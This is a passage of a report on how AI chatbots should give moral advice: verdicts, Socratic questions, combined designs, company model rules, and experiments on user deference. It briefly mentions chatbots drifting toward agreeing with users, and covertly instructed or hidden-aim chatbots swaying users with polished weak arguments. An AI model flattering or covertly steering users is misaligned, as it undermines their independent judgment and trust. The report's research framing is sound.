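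Putting a person in charge of the machine doesn't solve this. Vallor argues that supervisors are qualified to overrule a machine's decision only if they have made similar decisions themselves and had feedback on their successes and mistakes. Once machines make all such decisions, nobody can gain that experience. A supervisor may also have only a fraction of a second to respond, or hundreds of drones to watch. Vallor doubts that simulators could provide the experience, because they lack the detail and moral seriousness of real situations.

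Vallor says that whether a particular technology causes deskilling is an empirical question. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she argues that information technology could also help people develop moral skills. For example, she suggests giving soldiers better information about the morally relevant features of a battlefield and feedback on their decisions.

Evidence from other skills is at most suggestive of moral deskilling. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai 2024) cites research linking habitual GPS use to worse spatial memory. But a driver who always uses GPS may almost never navigate without it, while someone who asks a chatbot about one dilemma a month still makes many other moral decisions alone. Deskilling seems more likely when the AI handles most decisions of a certain kind, as in Vallor's military examples.

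The obvious objection is that right action matters more than moral skill when mistakes harm other people, such as patients. Vallor grants that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, that would have to count in their favor. But she thinks moral skill is valuable in itself, and that its loss would be regrettable even if machines produced equally good results. This argument will not persuade people who care only about results.

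Defenders of this view can also reply that a chatbot that only asks questions may lead to fewer mistakes overall. Suppose another chatbot gives verdicts, and they are wrong in 10 of 100 cases. A pharmacist who always follows them gets out of practice, and gets 30 of 100 cases wrong when she decides alone. A second pharmacist, after years with the chatbot that asks questions, gets 15 of 100 wrong with or without it. The first pharmacist makes fewer mistakes overall only if she consults her chatbot on more than three-quarters of her decisions. If she consults it on half, she gets 20 of 100 wrong.

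To find out which approach is better, researchers would need to replace the invented numbers with measurements of how accurate the verdicts are, how much skill people gain or lose, and how many decisions they make alone. People may make many decisions alone, because they ask for advice only when they notice a moral problem, and noticing one takes skill. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description* adds that the decisions left to people may be the hardest ones. An automated system that handles simple tasks well is likely to fail on difficult ones, which call for skills that people no longer practice.

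Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by preventing individuals from developing good character. A hospital might, for example, stop holding meetings about near misses because staff can ask a chatbot instead. Even if the chatbot asked excellent questions, it wouldn't make up for the loss of those meetings.

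### Inspiration and authority machines

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also argue for Socratic assistants, but they focus on how people learn from advice. If a friend tells you that it's raining and you believe him, you are relying on his authority. If he points at the window and you look, you see it for yourself. They call this second kind of learning inspiration.

An authority machine gives users moral advice to follow, such as "you should order the vegan pizza instead of the steak", while an inspiration machine gives them something to think about. Either machine can use questions or statements. A pointed question can work as a verdict, and a statement that steak is the right choice because it will give the most pleasure can inspire a user who then notices they had been relying on that reason and wonders whether it is a good one.

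Inspiration can be useful even when its source is unreliable. In one example, a colleague always jokes that a biologist has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. A chatbot could help in the same way without being a moral expert, provided that the user can check the point herself.

They also draw on the philosopher Iskra Fileva's argument that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment. Someone who always defers benefits from other people's moral thinking without contributing to it, and won't notice when the authority is wrong. The risk grows when millions of people consult the same few chatbots, because they could all adopt the same error.

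An inspiration machine is hard to build because users have to take its output seriously enough to think about it, but not so seriously that they simply accept it. The same message could inspire one user to think and lead another to defer to it, so designers have to test how people respond, not just read the machine's replies, to know which kind they have built.

The argument also relies on Landes, Voinea and Uszkai's definition of moral enhancement, which requires an improvement in people's motives. By that standard, a machine that merely gets people to do the right thing doesn't qualify, even if it protects many people. A Socratic assistant might not qualify either. Lara and Deckers admit that theirs can't directly correct a weak will or strong emotions, and they only hope that good arguments will indirectly change how people feel.

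### Loaded questions and clever excuses

Anyone who asks questions has to choose which ones to ask. The assistant asked the pharmacist how her silence would look to the next patient, but it could have asked how a report would look to a colleague who was already having a bad month. Both questions are fair, but the first pushes her toward reporting and the second toward silence, and she may not have time to consider them all.

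Lara answers that the assistant should be neutral about values but not about standards of reasoning. It should insist on accurate facts, clear concepts and consistency, and present as many defensible positions as possible. But standards of reasoning can themselves introduce values. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to object when someone justifies one action by its effect on everyone's happiness and another by respect for persons regardless of happiness, and then to ask for a higher principle that reconciles the two. Some moral theories hold that there are several basic duties and no higher principle that ranks them. A user who holds such a theory isn't inconsistent, but the assistant would be pressing her to give it up.

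Another of their sample questions asks whether the user knows that her view "is not a common value". They intend the question to make people think more carefully, not to make them conform. Still, it could have discouraged an early opponent of slavery, which conflicts with their own worry about blocking moral progress.

Defenders of this view can accept that no questioner is perfectly neutral and still argue that questions leave people freer than verdicts do. The pharmacist can give an answer the assistant didn't expect, or reject the question. Researchers have begun to test whether questions steer people less than verdicts in practice.

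Reflection may also help people defend what they already wanted to do. The Socratic procedure could encourage this, because the pharmacist answers first, which prevents her from copying the assistant but also gives her a position to defend. Lara considers a related objection, that teaching people to argue without teaching them values would make them sophists, able to argue for anything. He replies that many widely held moral views would not meet a requirement for consistency, clear concepts and accurate facts.

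People can remove an inconsistency in more than one way. A pharmacist who realizes that she would report a colleague she dislikes but not a friend can decide to report both or neither. If she wants to protect her friend, she may decide to report neither and feel that she has become more principled. Experiments can test how often this happens by measuring whether reflection makes people more responsive to good arguments or just better at defending their first answer.

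Lara and Deckers also expect people to act more readily on conclusions they have reached themselves, partly because they take pride in them. Researchers could test this too, by comparing how many people follow through after an AI questions them with how many do after it gives them a verdict. But they would have to check what people had decided, since someone who has talked herself into keeping quiet may be just as proud of her conclusion.

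## The view that answers and questions should be combined

Both sides make large concessions. Hills accepts that some people should simply do as they are told, and Giubilini and Savulescu expect users to learn from verdicts they dislike. A third view builds on these concessions and holds that neither verdicts nor questions are best in general. An AI could decide how much of the answer to give based on who is asking and what is at stake. Or it could ask questions first, to get the person thinking, and then give an answer.

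### The assistance dilemma

People who write teaching software face this choice whenever a student gets stuck. The learning researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called it the assistance dilemma. Suppose a student can't find the next step in a geometry proof. If the program shows it to her immediately, she copies it and skips the thinking that would have taught her to find such steps herself. If the program waits too long, she guesses or gives up, and may learn just as little.

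LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes how much help to give students as a central battle in the "education wars" between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery learning. LearnLab, a learning-science research center in Pittsburgh, doesn't expect either side to be right. The best level of help depends on the lesson's goal and what the student already knows, so researchers have to find it by measurement.

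Many tutoring programs compromise by giving a sequence of hints. The first might point to part of the diagram, the second might name the theorem, and the last gives the step itself. A chatbot could do the same for the pharmacist. It could ask what would have happened if the nurse hadn't checked, then mention the labels, then explain that the hospital can't fix a label it doesn't know about, and finally tell her to report. But a student in a hurry can click through to the last hint, and the pharmacist can likewise type "just tell me" to skip to the answer.

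Applying the idea to moral questions raises a bigger difficulty. A geometry program has the correct answer, so it can detect when a student has gone wrong. If the pharmacist still wants to keep quiet after three hints, the chatbot can't reliably determine whether she is stuck or has a reasonable disagreement with it. Still, the assistance dilemma suggests some predictions about moral advice.

People who know little about a subject need more of the answer. A trainee in her first week may not know what near-miss reports are for, so if asked what a report would achieve, she could only guess. Reasoned advice would give her an example to learn from. A pharmacist with twenty years' experience already knows this, and a question about her friendship with the colleague may help her more than an explanation. But if she is too lenient with friends, she may still need someone to tell her so.

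The other predictions match two of the arguments for verdicts. A chatbot should give more of the answer when time is short, and when a mistake would harm other people, even if the user loses a chance to practice. If the pharmacist were deciding over several months whether to leave the profession, a week of questions would do her little harm.

These considerations can conflict. The trainee may need an answer tonight because a patient is at risk, and may also need practice because she will face such decisions for decades. The chatbot could answer the urgent question and later give her invented cases to practice on, where no one can be harmed. Vallor's doubts about simulators for soldiers would apply to these cases, since her decisions wouldn't put a real colleague's job at risk.

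### Answering before seeing the AI's view

The simplest combined design is the delayed verdict. The pharmacist first writes down what she would do, her main reason and how sure she is. The chatbot then gives its verdict and reasons. She compares the two answers, decides again, and notes what, if anything, changed her mind.

Her first answer can't be a copy of the chatbot's, so she can see where they disagree. If each of them gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong and their errors are unrelated, as in the earlier example, they disagree on 18% of the questions and are both wrong on 1%. If she then adopts the chatbot's answer whenever they disagree, her final answers are wrong on 10%, the same as if she had copied it from the start. If she instead investigates the disagreements and resolves two-thirds of them correctly, she is wrong on 7%.

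So the order alone doesn't improve her final answers. It helps if she, or someone else who sees both answers, resolves the disagreements well. She may also defend her first answer against a good argument, as can happen in a Socratic conversation. Researchers have tested mixtures of questions and answers on students, and answer-first designs exist for people who review the work of AI systems, but the tasks in both cases usually have right answers.

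### Several advisors with opposed views

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, agree with Lara and Deckers that AI should help people reason for themselves, but they think a single neutral questioner is a poor way to do it. The real Socrates argued for his own opinions and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". An assistant that only checks facts, definitions and logic leaves out much of what made talking with him valuable.

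Volkman and Gabriels also think that moral progress has come through people with different outlooks arguing in speech and in books. They compare this to science, which copes with scientists' tendency to favor their own hypotheses because other scientists favor different ones and look for the flaws. A single neutral machine would remove the differences in outlook that make this process work.

They therefore propose a set of "AI mentors", each trained on a different tradition of thought. One might speak as the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, another as Confucius, and others as modern thinkers. The mentors would argue with the user and with each other, and the user would decide what to accept. Developers could build them one at a time. In 2023, the main evidence that such mentors were feasible was a version of GPT-3 trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett often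 mistook its output for his own writing. Current chatbots can take on such roles when asked.

In the pharmacist's case, a utilitarian mentor might focus on the next patient's safety and argue for a report. A Confucian mentor might focus on what she owes her friend and urge her to speak to him first. A third might ask whether she would want every pharmacist in the hospital to keep quiet in her position. Each mentor can take a side, so she gets more than questions, but the system as a whole gives no verdict.

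She could leave this conversation more confused than she began. Volkman and Gabriels accept that their system may make moral improvement harder and that a discussion may end without an answer. They think philosophers should make things harder, because people gain skill by struggling with questions. That is a reasonable defense of a course of study, but it doesn't help someone whose shift ends in ten minutes. They allow that urgency can justify giving up some accuracy for speed.

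They would judge the system by whether its users discuss moral questions with more clarity, cogency, depth and sensitivity, as a teacher would judge a philosophy student. They say that whether the system can produce this improvement is an empirical question, and they offer no test of their own.

A further problem is that several voices can come from one model. If the same company trains the Stoic, the Confucian and the utilitarian from the same underlying system, all three could miss that this hospital punishes staff who file reports. The pharmacist would then mistake something closer to one opinion for three independent ones.

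### Disagreement followed by a summary

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, describe CONSIDER, a working prototype that gives the user one opponent instead of several mentors. They built it for bitterly divided public questions such as abortion, immigration and war, which people increasingly avoid discussing because they fear the social cost. A session has five stages:

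1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a particular war was justified.
2. An AI asks what she believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which she confirms or corrects.
3. A second AI uses the summary to write a profile of someone who disagrees with her, including that person's core values, the commitments they won't give up, and their main reason for rejecting her view.
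4. A third AI argues with her from that profile. It also asks questions and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values.
5. Other AIs analyze the transcript. They list points of agreement, disagreement and possible agreement, show which moral concerns came up, and assess how far she acknowledged the limits of her own knowledge.

The third stage addresses chatbots' common tendency to drift toward agreeing with the user. The opponent's position is recorded before the argument starts, so the user's wording is less likely to change it.

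Hohnen-Ford and colleagues base their aim on John Stuart Mill's three reasons for listening to people we disagree with: they may be right, they may be wrong overall but partly right, and even if they are entirely wrong, answering them helps us understand our own view, which otherwise becomes a "dead dogma" that we repeat out of habit. None of these benefits requires the two sides to move closer together, so the researchers reject the usual measure of success in experiments with AI on polarized topics, a shift toward the middle of a scale. They add that such a shift can also come from fatigue or deference.

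CONSIDER would suit the pharmacist less well. It argues against whatever the user believes, so if she already meant to report her colleague, it would make the case for silence. Mill would say that she could still gain from hearing it, but she has to act tonight, and if a well-written but wrong argument persuades her, the next patient may be harmed. The final stage is also less neutral than it looks. CONSIDER gives no verdict on abortion, but it does judge how humbly the user argued, and a user who wants a good assessment might concede points she had no reason to concede.

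So far, the evidence consists of a seminar in February 2026 at which 16 experts tried the prototype and discussed its risks. Users might prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people, or treat the conversation as a contest to win. Being challenged on a question tied to their identity might harden their views. The prototype, which runs on Llama 3 models, can't search for evidence, so it may let false claims pass. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test whether users understand their own and opposing views better afterwards, and for longer studies to see whether they become more willing to discuss these subjects with other people.

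### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Most people will take a moral disagreement to a general chatbot rather than a special tool, so the written rules of chatbot companies matter more in practice than any prototype. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and includes rules for moral questions and personal decisions. This report describes the October 2025 version. OpenAI has since revised the document, but its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rule on moral questions in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026.

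Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) does the same job for the company's Claude models. According to the legal-affairs publication Lawfare, it asks for "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions. The main rules fit the five forms of help as follows:

| Company | Kind of question | Instruction to the model | Form of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Contested moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal | Generally present laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance | Balanced considerations |
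| OpenAI | Violation of fundamental rights, such as slavery | State clearly that it is wrong | Verdict, with or without reasons |
| OpenAI | Question with no moral ambiguity, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports | Answer directly | Bare verdict |
| OpenAI | Personal decision, such as whether to leave a partner | Leave the decision to the user and help her think about it | Questions |
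| Anthropic | Contested political or social question | Present balanced perspectives and don't advocate | Balanced considerations |

Anthropic's guidance on personal decisions is harder to match to one of the five forms. Lawfare lists people's autonomy and right to self-determination among the constitution's core values. These values count against deciding for a user, but they don't obviously rule out giving an opinion when she asks for one. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, a summary of the document, says the company wants Claude to show judgment and sensitivity in real decisions. A model could do this with any of the five forms.

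OpenAI bases its rule for moral questions on how contested the question is. Under the assistance dilemma, the rule would also depend on how much the user knows, how much time she has and who gets hurt if she is wrong. The difference matters for the pharmacist because her question falls between OpenAI's examples. She gets both sides if the model treats it as a contested moral question, and a question about how she feels if the model treats it as a personal decision, like the break-up. She gets a verdict only if the model finds no real ambiguity about protecting patients.

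None of the rules in the table calls for a delayed verdict. In one reply that OpenAI approves, the model sets out both sides of the affirmative action debate and asks for the user's view, but doesn't then give its own. When a user insists that it pick a side in a debate, the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin. The result is technically a verdict, but it is obviously arbitrary, so nobody has a reason to defer to it.

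Users can get around some of this. OpenAI lets its models argue for almost any position on request, so the pharmacist could ask for the best case for silence and then the best case for reporting. This would give her something like Volkman and Gabriels' opposed mentors, but she would have to think of asking. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues suggest that general chatbots could instead automatically switch to a structured discussion when a contested moral topic comes up.

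Written rules are also an imperfect guide to what models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

### A verdict in disguise

Critics can argue that combined designs still influence users as a verdict would, while appearing to respect their autonomy. Suppose the chatbot asks the pharmacist what she thinks, lets her explain, and then says that it would file the report, and she files it. She may remember working the problem out herself, although she would have done whatever the chatbot recommended. If the chatbot had simply given its verdict, she would at least know that she had taken its advice.

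Designs that never state a verdict are open to the same charge. Whoever builds a set of mentors decides which traditions to include and which mentor speaks last. CONSIDER's summary of the user's position may use words that she wouldn't have chosen, and she may adopt them. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues see this as a risk of repeated use, and think that asking her to confirm the summary only partly guards against it. OpenAI's balanced answers don't treat all views equally either, because the model is supposed to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. On a moral question, this can give the popular view more space. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also instruct them to argue for one side without the user knowing.

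Volkman and Gabriels raise a related problem for advisors that leave the final decision to the user. If the advisor only helps people apply the values they already have, it can't improve them much. If it nudges them toward particular values, anyone who doesn't share those values must either follow its advice or remain wrong by its standards. A delayed verdict faces the same difficulty when the user and the AI disagree about values.

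Defenders can reply that someone who accepts a good argument because it is good still judges independently, so influence isn't the problem. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* applies a similar standard to technologies meant to make people morally better. Such technologies are acceptable when they assist critical reflection and engagement with reasons, and the person still improves mainly through that reflection and engagement. By this standard, a chatbot may state its view as long as the pharmacist's own reasoning still determines her conclusion.

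The reply succeeds only if her own reasoning protects her from being swayed by weak arguments. Researchers could test this by giving people invented cases and recording their answers before the AI gives its own. The AI would then argue for reporting with half the people and for silence with the other half, giving some people strong reasons and others weak ones. If people moved toward the AI's side just as often when its reasons were weak, the questions beforehand would have done little to protect them. A comparison group that got the verdict immediately would show whether being asked first made any difference.

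Designers can also make the influence easier for users to see. The chatbot could tell the pharmacist at the start that it has a view and will give it whenever she asks. At the end, it could show her first answer, in her own words, next to her last. But many people would ask for the view at once, and get no more practice than they would from an ordinary verdict.

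## Do people weigh the reasons behind an AI's moral advice or defer to it?

When an AI gives reasons for its moral advice, people still judge for themselves if they weigh those reasons rather than defer to the recommendation. A pharmacist who reports an error after talking to a chatbot may not know whether its argument or its recommendation changed her mind, so researchers can't find out just by asking her. Instead, they change one part of the advice at a time and see whether people's answers change.

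### How an experiment can separate the two

Researchers can vary how credible the advisor seems, whether the advice includes reasons, and how good those reasons are. Each change should have a different effect on people who weigh reasons and people who defer.

| What the researchers change | If people weigh reasons | If people defer |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advisor | Little difference | The more credible advisor persuades more |
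| Presence of reasons | Reasoned advice persuades more than a bare verdict | Little difference |
| Quality of the reasons | Strong reasons persuade more than weak ones | Little difference |

None of these comparisons is conclusive on its own. Some people may defer to any advisor that isn't obviously broken, so they would follow the expert and the chatbot equally. A pharmacist who hears only "Report it" may think of the reasons herself, so the bare verdict would persuade her as much as reasoned advice even though she hadn't deferred. If reasoned advice persuades more, that may be because people weighed the reasons, or only because giving reasons made the advisor look competent.

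### ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They started a new conversation each time and changed only the wording. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

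The researchers kept three answers on each side and recruited 1,851 Americans, each of whom read one of the answers along with a version of the trolley problem. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, someone can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger. Some participants learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others were told that the same text came from a "moral advisor".

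The advice reversed the majority view of the footbridge case. In a follow-up by the same researchers, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), 63% of participants approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT argued for it, and 25% approved when it argued against it. For the moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%.

Krügel and colleagues conclude that the advice had almost the same effect whichever source people believed it came from. This is convincing for the switch case but less so for the footbridge case, where the gap was 55 percentage points with the moral advisor and 38 with ChatGPT. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054), so people may well have deferred somewhat more to the human advisor.

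When asked whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% of participants said yes, but only 67% thought that the other participants would have. The 80% figure could be accurate, because ChatGPT's advice could have produced a 38-point gap by changing the minds of an average of 19% of the people in each group, while the other 81% would have made the same judgment anyway.

Better evidence comes from comparing what the groups said they would have thought without the advice. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have given similar answers. But people who had read ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have approved of it anyway, and this gap was about as large as the one in their actual judgments. Some of them had apparently adopted ChatGPT's view and believed they would have reached it on their own.

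The analysis covers only the 767 participants (41%) who could later say both who had advised them and what the advice was. The study had no group without advice, so the results show how far apart the two kinds of advice left people, but not how far either moved them from what they would otherwise have thought. Above all, every piece of advice came with an argument, so participants could have been weighing the reasons or deferring to the adviser.

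### Taking the argument away

In the follow-up, some participants got ChatGPT's verdict without its argument. The researchers analyzed data from 1,269 people, who all read the same sacrificial dilemma. The advice was for or against the sacrifice, from ChatGPT or a moral advisor, and with or without an argument, which made eight conditions.

| ChatGPT's advice | Approved after advice for the sacrifice | Approved after advice against it | Gap |
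|---|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The arguments didn't make either ChatGPT's or the moral advisor's advice more persuasive. The study might have been too small to detect an effect, but if the eight groups were about equal in size, a rough 95% confidence interval for what ChatGPT's arguments added to the gap runs from minus 25 points to plus 3. ChatGPT's arguments in this study are therefore unlikely to have helped much.

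Better arguments might have made a difference. These came from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, whose arguments Krügel and colleagues had called well phrased but "not particularly deep". Anyone who reads a trolley problem can already see that five deaths are more than one, so a careful reader has no reason to be moved by hearing it again. One dilemma is also a narrow basis for conclusions about moral advice in general.

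The follow-up also excluded people who misremembered the advice. This makes sense for studying advice that people took in, but it could distort the comparison. A bare verdict is easier to remember than one surrounded by argument, so the remaining participants in the two groups may have differed in how attentively they read.

The paper's published version, *Justification optional*, suggests that advice may offer people an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone who finds both options terrible would be relieved to be told which to choose, and would care little about who gave the advice or what reasons they gave. Ikeda's (2024) findings in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* fit this explanation. Across two studies with 1,925 people, ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence,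 but trust in AI made no difference. Advice had less effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

### Advice about everyday choices

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments in the UK on more ordinary conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 for it online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side, and participants marked their answers on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

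In the first experiment, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. Some thought it came from ChatGPT, and others thought it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed source made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (58 out of 100) than ChatGPT (51).

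The experiment can't rule out a substantial difference in persuasiveness between the two advisors. The advice moved people by only about 13 points, and the published statistics imply that its effect could plausibly have been up to 13 points larger with one label, or up to 9 points larger with the other.

The second experiment gave people much better grounds for distrust. The 490 participants first answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, then helped to test an "AdviceAI". It gave one group useful advice, but the researchers had told it to give the other group useless advice. When a participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useful version at 38 and the useless one at −33.

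Both versions then gave the same GPT-4o advice on the dilemma the participant had already answered. Selfish and altruistic advice moved people's answers apart by about 24 points when AdviceAI had been useful before, and by about 29 when it had been useless. The difference is not statistically significant, and a bad record probably weakened the advice's effect by 5 points at most. This result is much harder to dismiss than the one from the first experiment.

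By the end, participants rated the useless version at about 0, up from −33 earlier but still well below the useful version. They seem to have judged the latest answer largely on its own. That could mean they weighed its reasons, since a bad advisor can still give a good reason. But they could also have deferred to any answer that looked sensible.

The third experiment was designed to distinguish between these possibilities. AdviceAI was useful and recommended the selfish option in every condition, but the 663 participants were divided into three groups that differed in what came with the recommendation. One group got the reasons from the earlier experiments, such as the extra money and the likelihood that the uncle would understand. Another got a neutral description of the dilemma, which matched the length of the other advice without adding a reason. The last group got absurd reasons, such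 as that laptops are known to become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favored the higher price.

People who got no reasons became about 7 points more selfish. The published averages imply that people who got the ordinary reasons became about 10 points more selfish, which wasn't a significant difference. The absurd reasons backfired, and people who read them became about 7 points more altruistic.

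### Deference that isn't blind

If people deferred blindly, the squirrels wouldn't have mattered, because the recommendation was the same. If people mainly weighed the reasons, the ordinary reasons should have worked clearly better than none. Landes and colleagues propose that people do something in between, checking the advice for obvious faults and going along with it if it seems good enough, much as someone might run a few lines of code from a chatbot after a quick look, without working out whether the code is correct.

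The pharmacist would then reject "Report it, because the labels have feelings" but might accept "Report it" alone as readily as the same advice with a careful explanation. A check like this protects her from nonsense but not from a weak argument in good prose, which a chatbot with a hidden aim would presumably give her.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) uses the same idea to explain why it found no detectable difference between the switch and footbridge cases in how often AI counterarguments reversed people's judgments. It suggests that people may have applied the same quick check to both cases, but the result doesn't test this idea.

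The third experiment shows that a recommendation can sway people without reasons, but its null result doesn't show that reasons have no effect, which limits its support for deference. The published statistics imply that ordinary reasons added about 3 points to the effect of the bare recommendation, with a 95% interval from minus 1 to plus 7. At the top of that range, reasons would double the effect. The best estimate is that the recommendation alone accounted for about 70% of the effect of the reasoned advice.

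The reasons weren't very good, either. In the first experiment, people who read selfish advice rated its quality 39 out of 100 on average, while those who read altruistic advice rated theirs 79. The researchers chose the selfish advice for the third experiment because it had moved people more in the second. But someone who weighs reasons carefully should give little weight to poor ones, so using the altruistic advice might have given the reasons a better chance to make a difference.

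Another problem is that the description after the bare recommendation ended with the higher offer, and rereading it could have made the extra $100 more tempting. The money is the obvious reason to choose the selfish option, and people didn't need AdviceAI to mention it. A group that reread the dilemma without any recommendation would have shown how much people's answers shifted for these reasons.

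Even if all the movement came from deference, it was limited. People's first answers averaged about 75 points from the selfish end of the scale, and the reasoned advice moved them about 10 points toward it, or 13% of the way. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* cites a review finding that people tend to give other people's advice a weight of about 20% to 30%. Most participants seem to have combined the recommendation with their own view instead of simply adopting it.

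Participants' own accounts were again a poor guide to the advice's influence. Those who got the ordinary reasons reported more rethinking than those who got none, although their answers didn't move significantly further. Most people also said the advice hadn't affected their answer. A company that asks users whether its chatbot helped them think for themselves could get encouraging replies from people who had deferred to it.

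### Evidence that reasons do matter

A Russian experiment suggests the opposite. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's studies, in which people heard a group give the wrong answer before giving their own. The researchers assigned 165 people to a control group or one of three test groups. One test group judged 18 trolley-like dilemmas on a video call, each time after four of the six actors on the call had given the same answer. The other two heard an AI's answer first, either alone or with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. In 12 of the dilemmas, the answers participants heard went against prevailing moral norms.

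People agreed with the AI considerably more when it gave reasons (d = 0.80, conventionally a large effect), and about as much as they agreed with the actors. Their agreement with the AI also seems to have been sincere, since under 3% of the spoken answers in the group whose AI gave reasons differed from the ones participants wrote down privately, compared with 56% in the group with the actors.

The experiment was small, with about 40 people in each group, and the AI was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. The paper's measure of agreement is also hard to interpret. It scores people by how close their answers were to a set of reference answers. According to the paper, the reference answers came from the control group, but the AI was supposed to contradict that group's views.

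The result may still be compatible with the British one. Keeping an extra $100 is a familiar kind of advice, so people may accept it without reasons after a quick check. An AI that repeatedly gives answers most people find immoral looks faulty, and participants who heard no reasons described their AI as "soulless" or not fully trained. A justification could have removed that suspicion. If so, reasons would matter most when a verdict seems wrong, because they make it acceptable enough to defer to.

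The interviews hint at both weighing and deference. One participant had thought an option categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that everyone involved had been in the same position, which sounds like considering a reason. Another supposed that the AI had all the moral norms "uploaded into him", which sounds more like trust in an expert. So even a clear advantage for reasoned advice doesn't show that people weighed the reasons.

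Park and colleagues studied which advisors people choose. Participants most often chose the advisor that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favored, which suggests that they were interested in being challenged on terms they accept. But when two advisors both made the recommendation that a participant's values favored, one for the participant's own reasons and the other for different ones, participants chose them about equally often (31% and 29%), so reasons alone made no detectable difference when the recommendation was the same.

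The preference for being challenged also faded when participants chose advisors for new tasks. When they could refuse all three advisors, they did so in 12% of choices about which to consult, 27% about which to let draft a message, and 38% about which to let act on their behalf. People evidently want to keep control of what happens. But the study measured which advisor they wanted, not whether their judgments changed, and someone can choose an advisor for the reasons it gives and still follow whatever it recommends.

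### Advice that comes after a decision

Krügel and colleagues gave people advice before they answered. Wolff (2026) did the same in three studies in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, and then tested what happens when people get advice after they have decided. That test is relevant to the delayed verdict, which is supposed to protect people's judgment by making them answer first.

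In the last study, 356 people, many of them students, made a choice in two everyday and two sacrificial dilemmas. After each choice, they read two sentences of advice, supposedly from ChatGPT or from an earlier participant whose portrait they saw, and then said whether they would make the same choice again. When the advice opposed their choice, they switched 13% of the time if it came from ChatGPT and 17% if it came from a person, but this difference wasn't reliable.

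The recommendation itself mattered much more. In the two everyday dilemmas, 25% to 35% of people who had chosen selfishly switched after altruistic advice, while about 10% switched the other way. In the footbridge case, 10 of the 31 people who would have pushed the stranger changed their minds when advised not to, while 5 of the 103 who had refused changed theirs.

Some people would have switched without any opposing advice. In the everyday dilemmas, Wolff's model estimates that people who had chosen selfishly stuck to their choice 93% of the time when the advice agreed with them and 76% when it didn't. For people who had chosen altruistically, the figures were 97% and 95%, so opposing advice hardly affected them.

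If nobody switched after hearing advice they agreed with, Wolff's switching rates would put approval of pushing the stranger at about 27% after advice for it and 16% after advice against it. That 11-point gap compares with 38 points in the earlier footbridge result, where ChatGPT advised people before they had answered. The comparison is rough, but committing to an answer before hearing advice may make people considerably less likely to be swayed by it.

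But the two studies also differed in country, wording and length of advice. Wolff didn't randomly assign people to get advice before or after deciding, so timing may not explain the difference. In their second and third experiments, Landes and colleagues also asked for an answer before giving advice, and the advice still moved people along the scale. Sticking to a first answer also doesn't show that someone judged independently.

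Wolff interprets all four studies as evidence that people use advice as a mental shortcut to save effort. Much of the evidence fits this explanation, but it also fits the explanation that people weigh reasons. In the third study, participants saw a human and an AI recommend opposite options. They showed no overall preference for either advisor and tended to follow the one they rated as more helpful. Someone who ignored the source and compared the arguments would do the same. Participants gave these ratings after deciding, and Wolff acknowledges that they may have called an advisor helpful because it agreed with them.

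### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether people weigh the reasons in moral advice, researchers would need strong reasons that people are unlikely to think of unaided. They could write cases like the pharmacist's, in which the near-identical labels are easy to overlook, and have people with opposing moral outlooks grade arguments for each side in advance. After giving a first answer, each participant would then get one of five things from a current chatbot:

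1. the case again, with no advice;
2. a bare verdict;
3. strong reasons with no verdict;
4. a verdict with strong reasons;
5. a verdict with weak reasons, just as long and just as well written.

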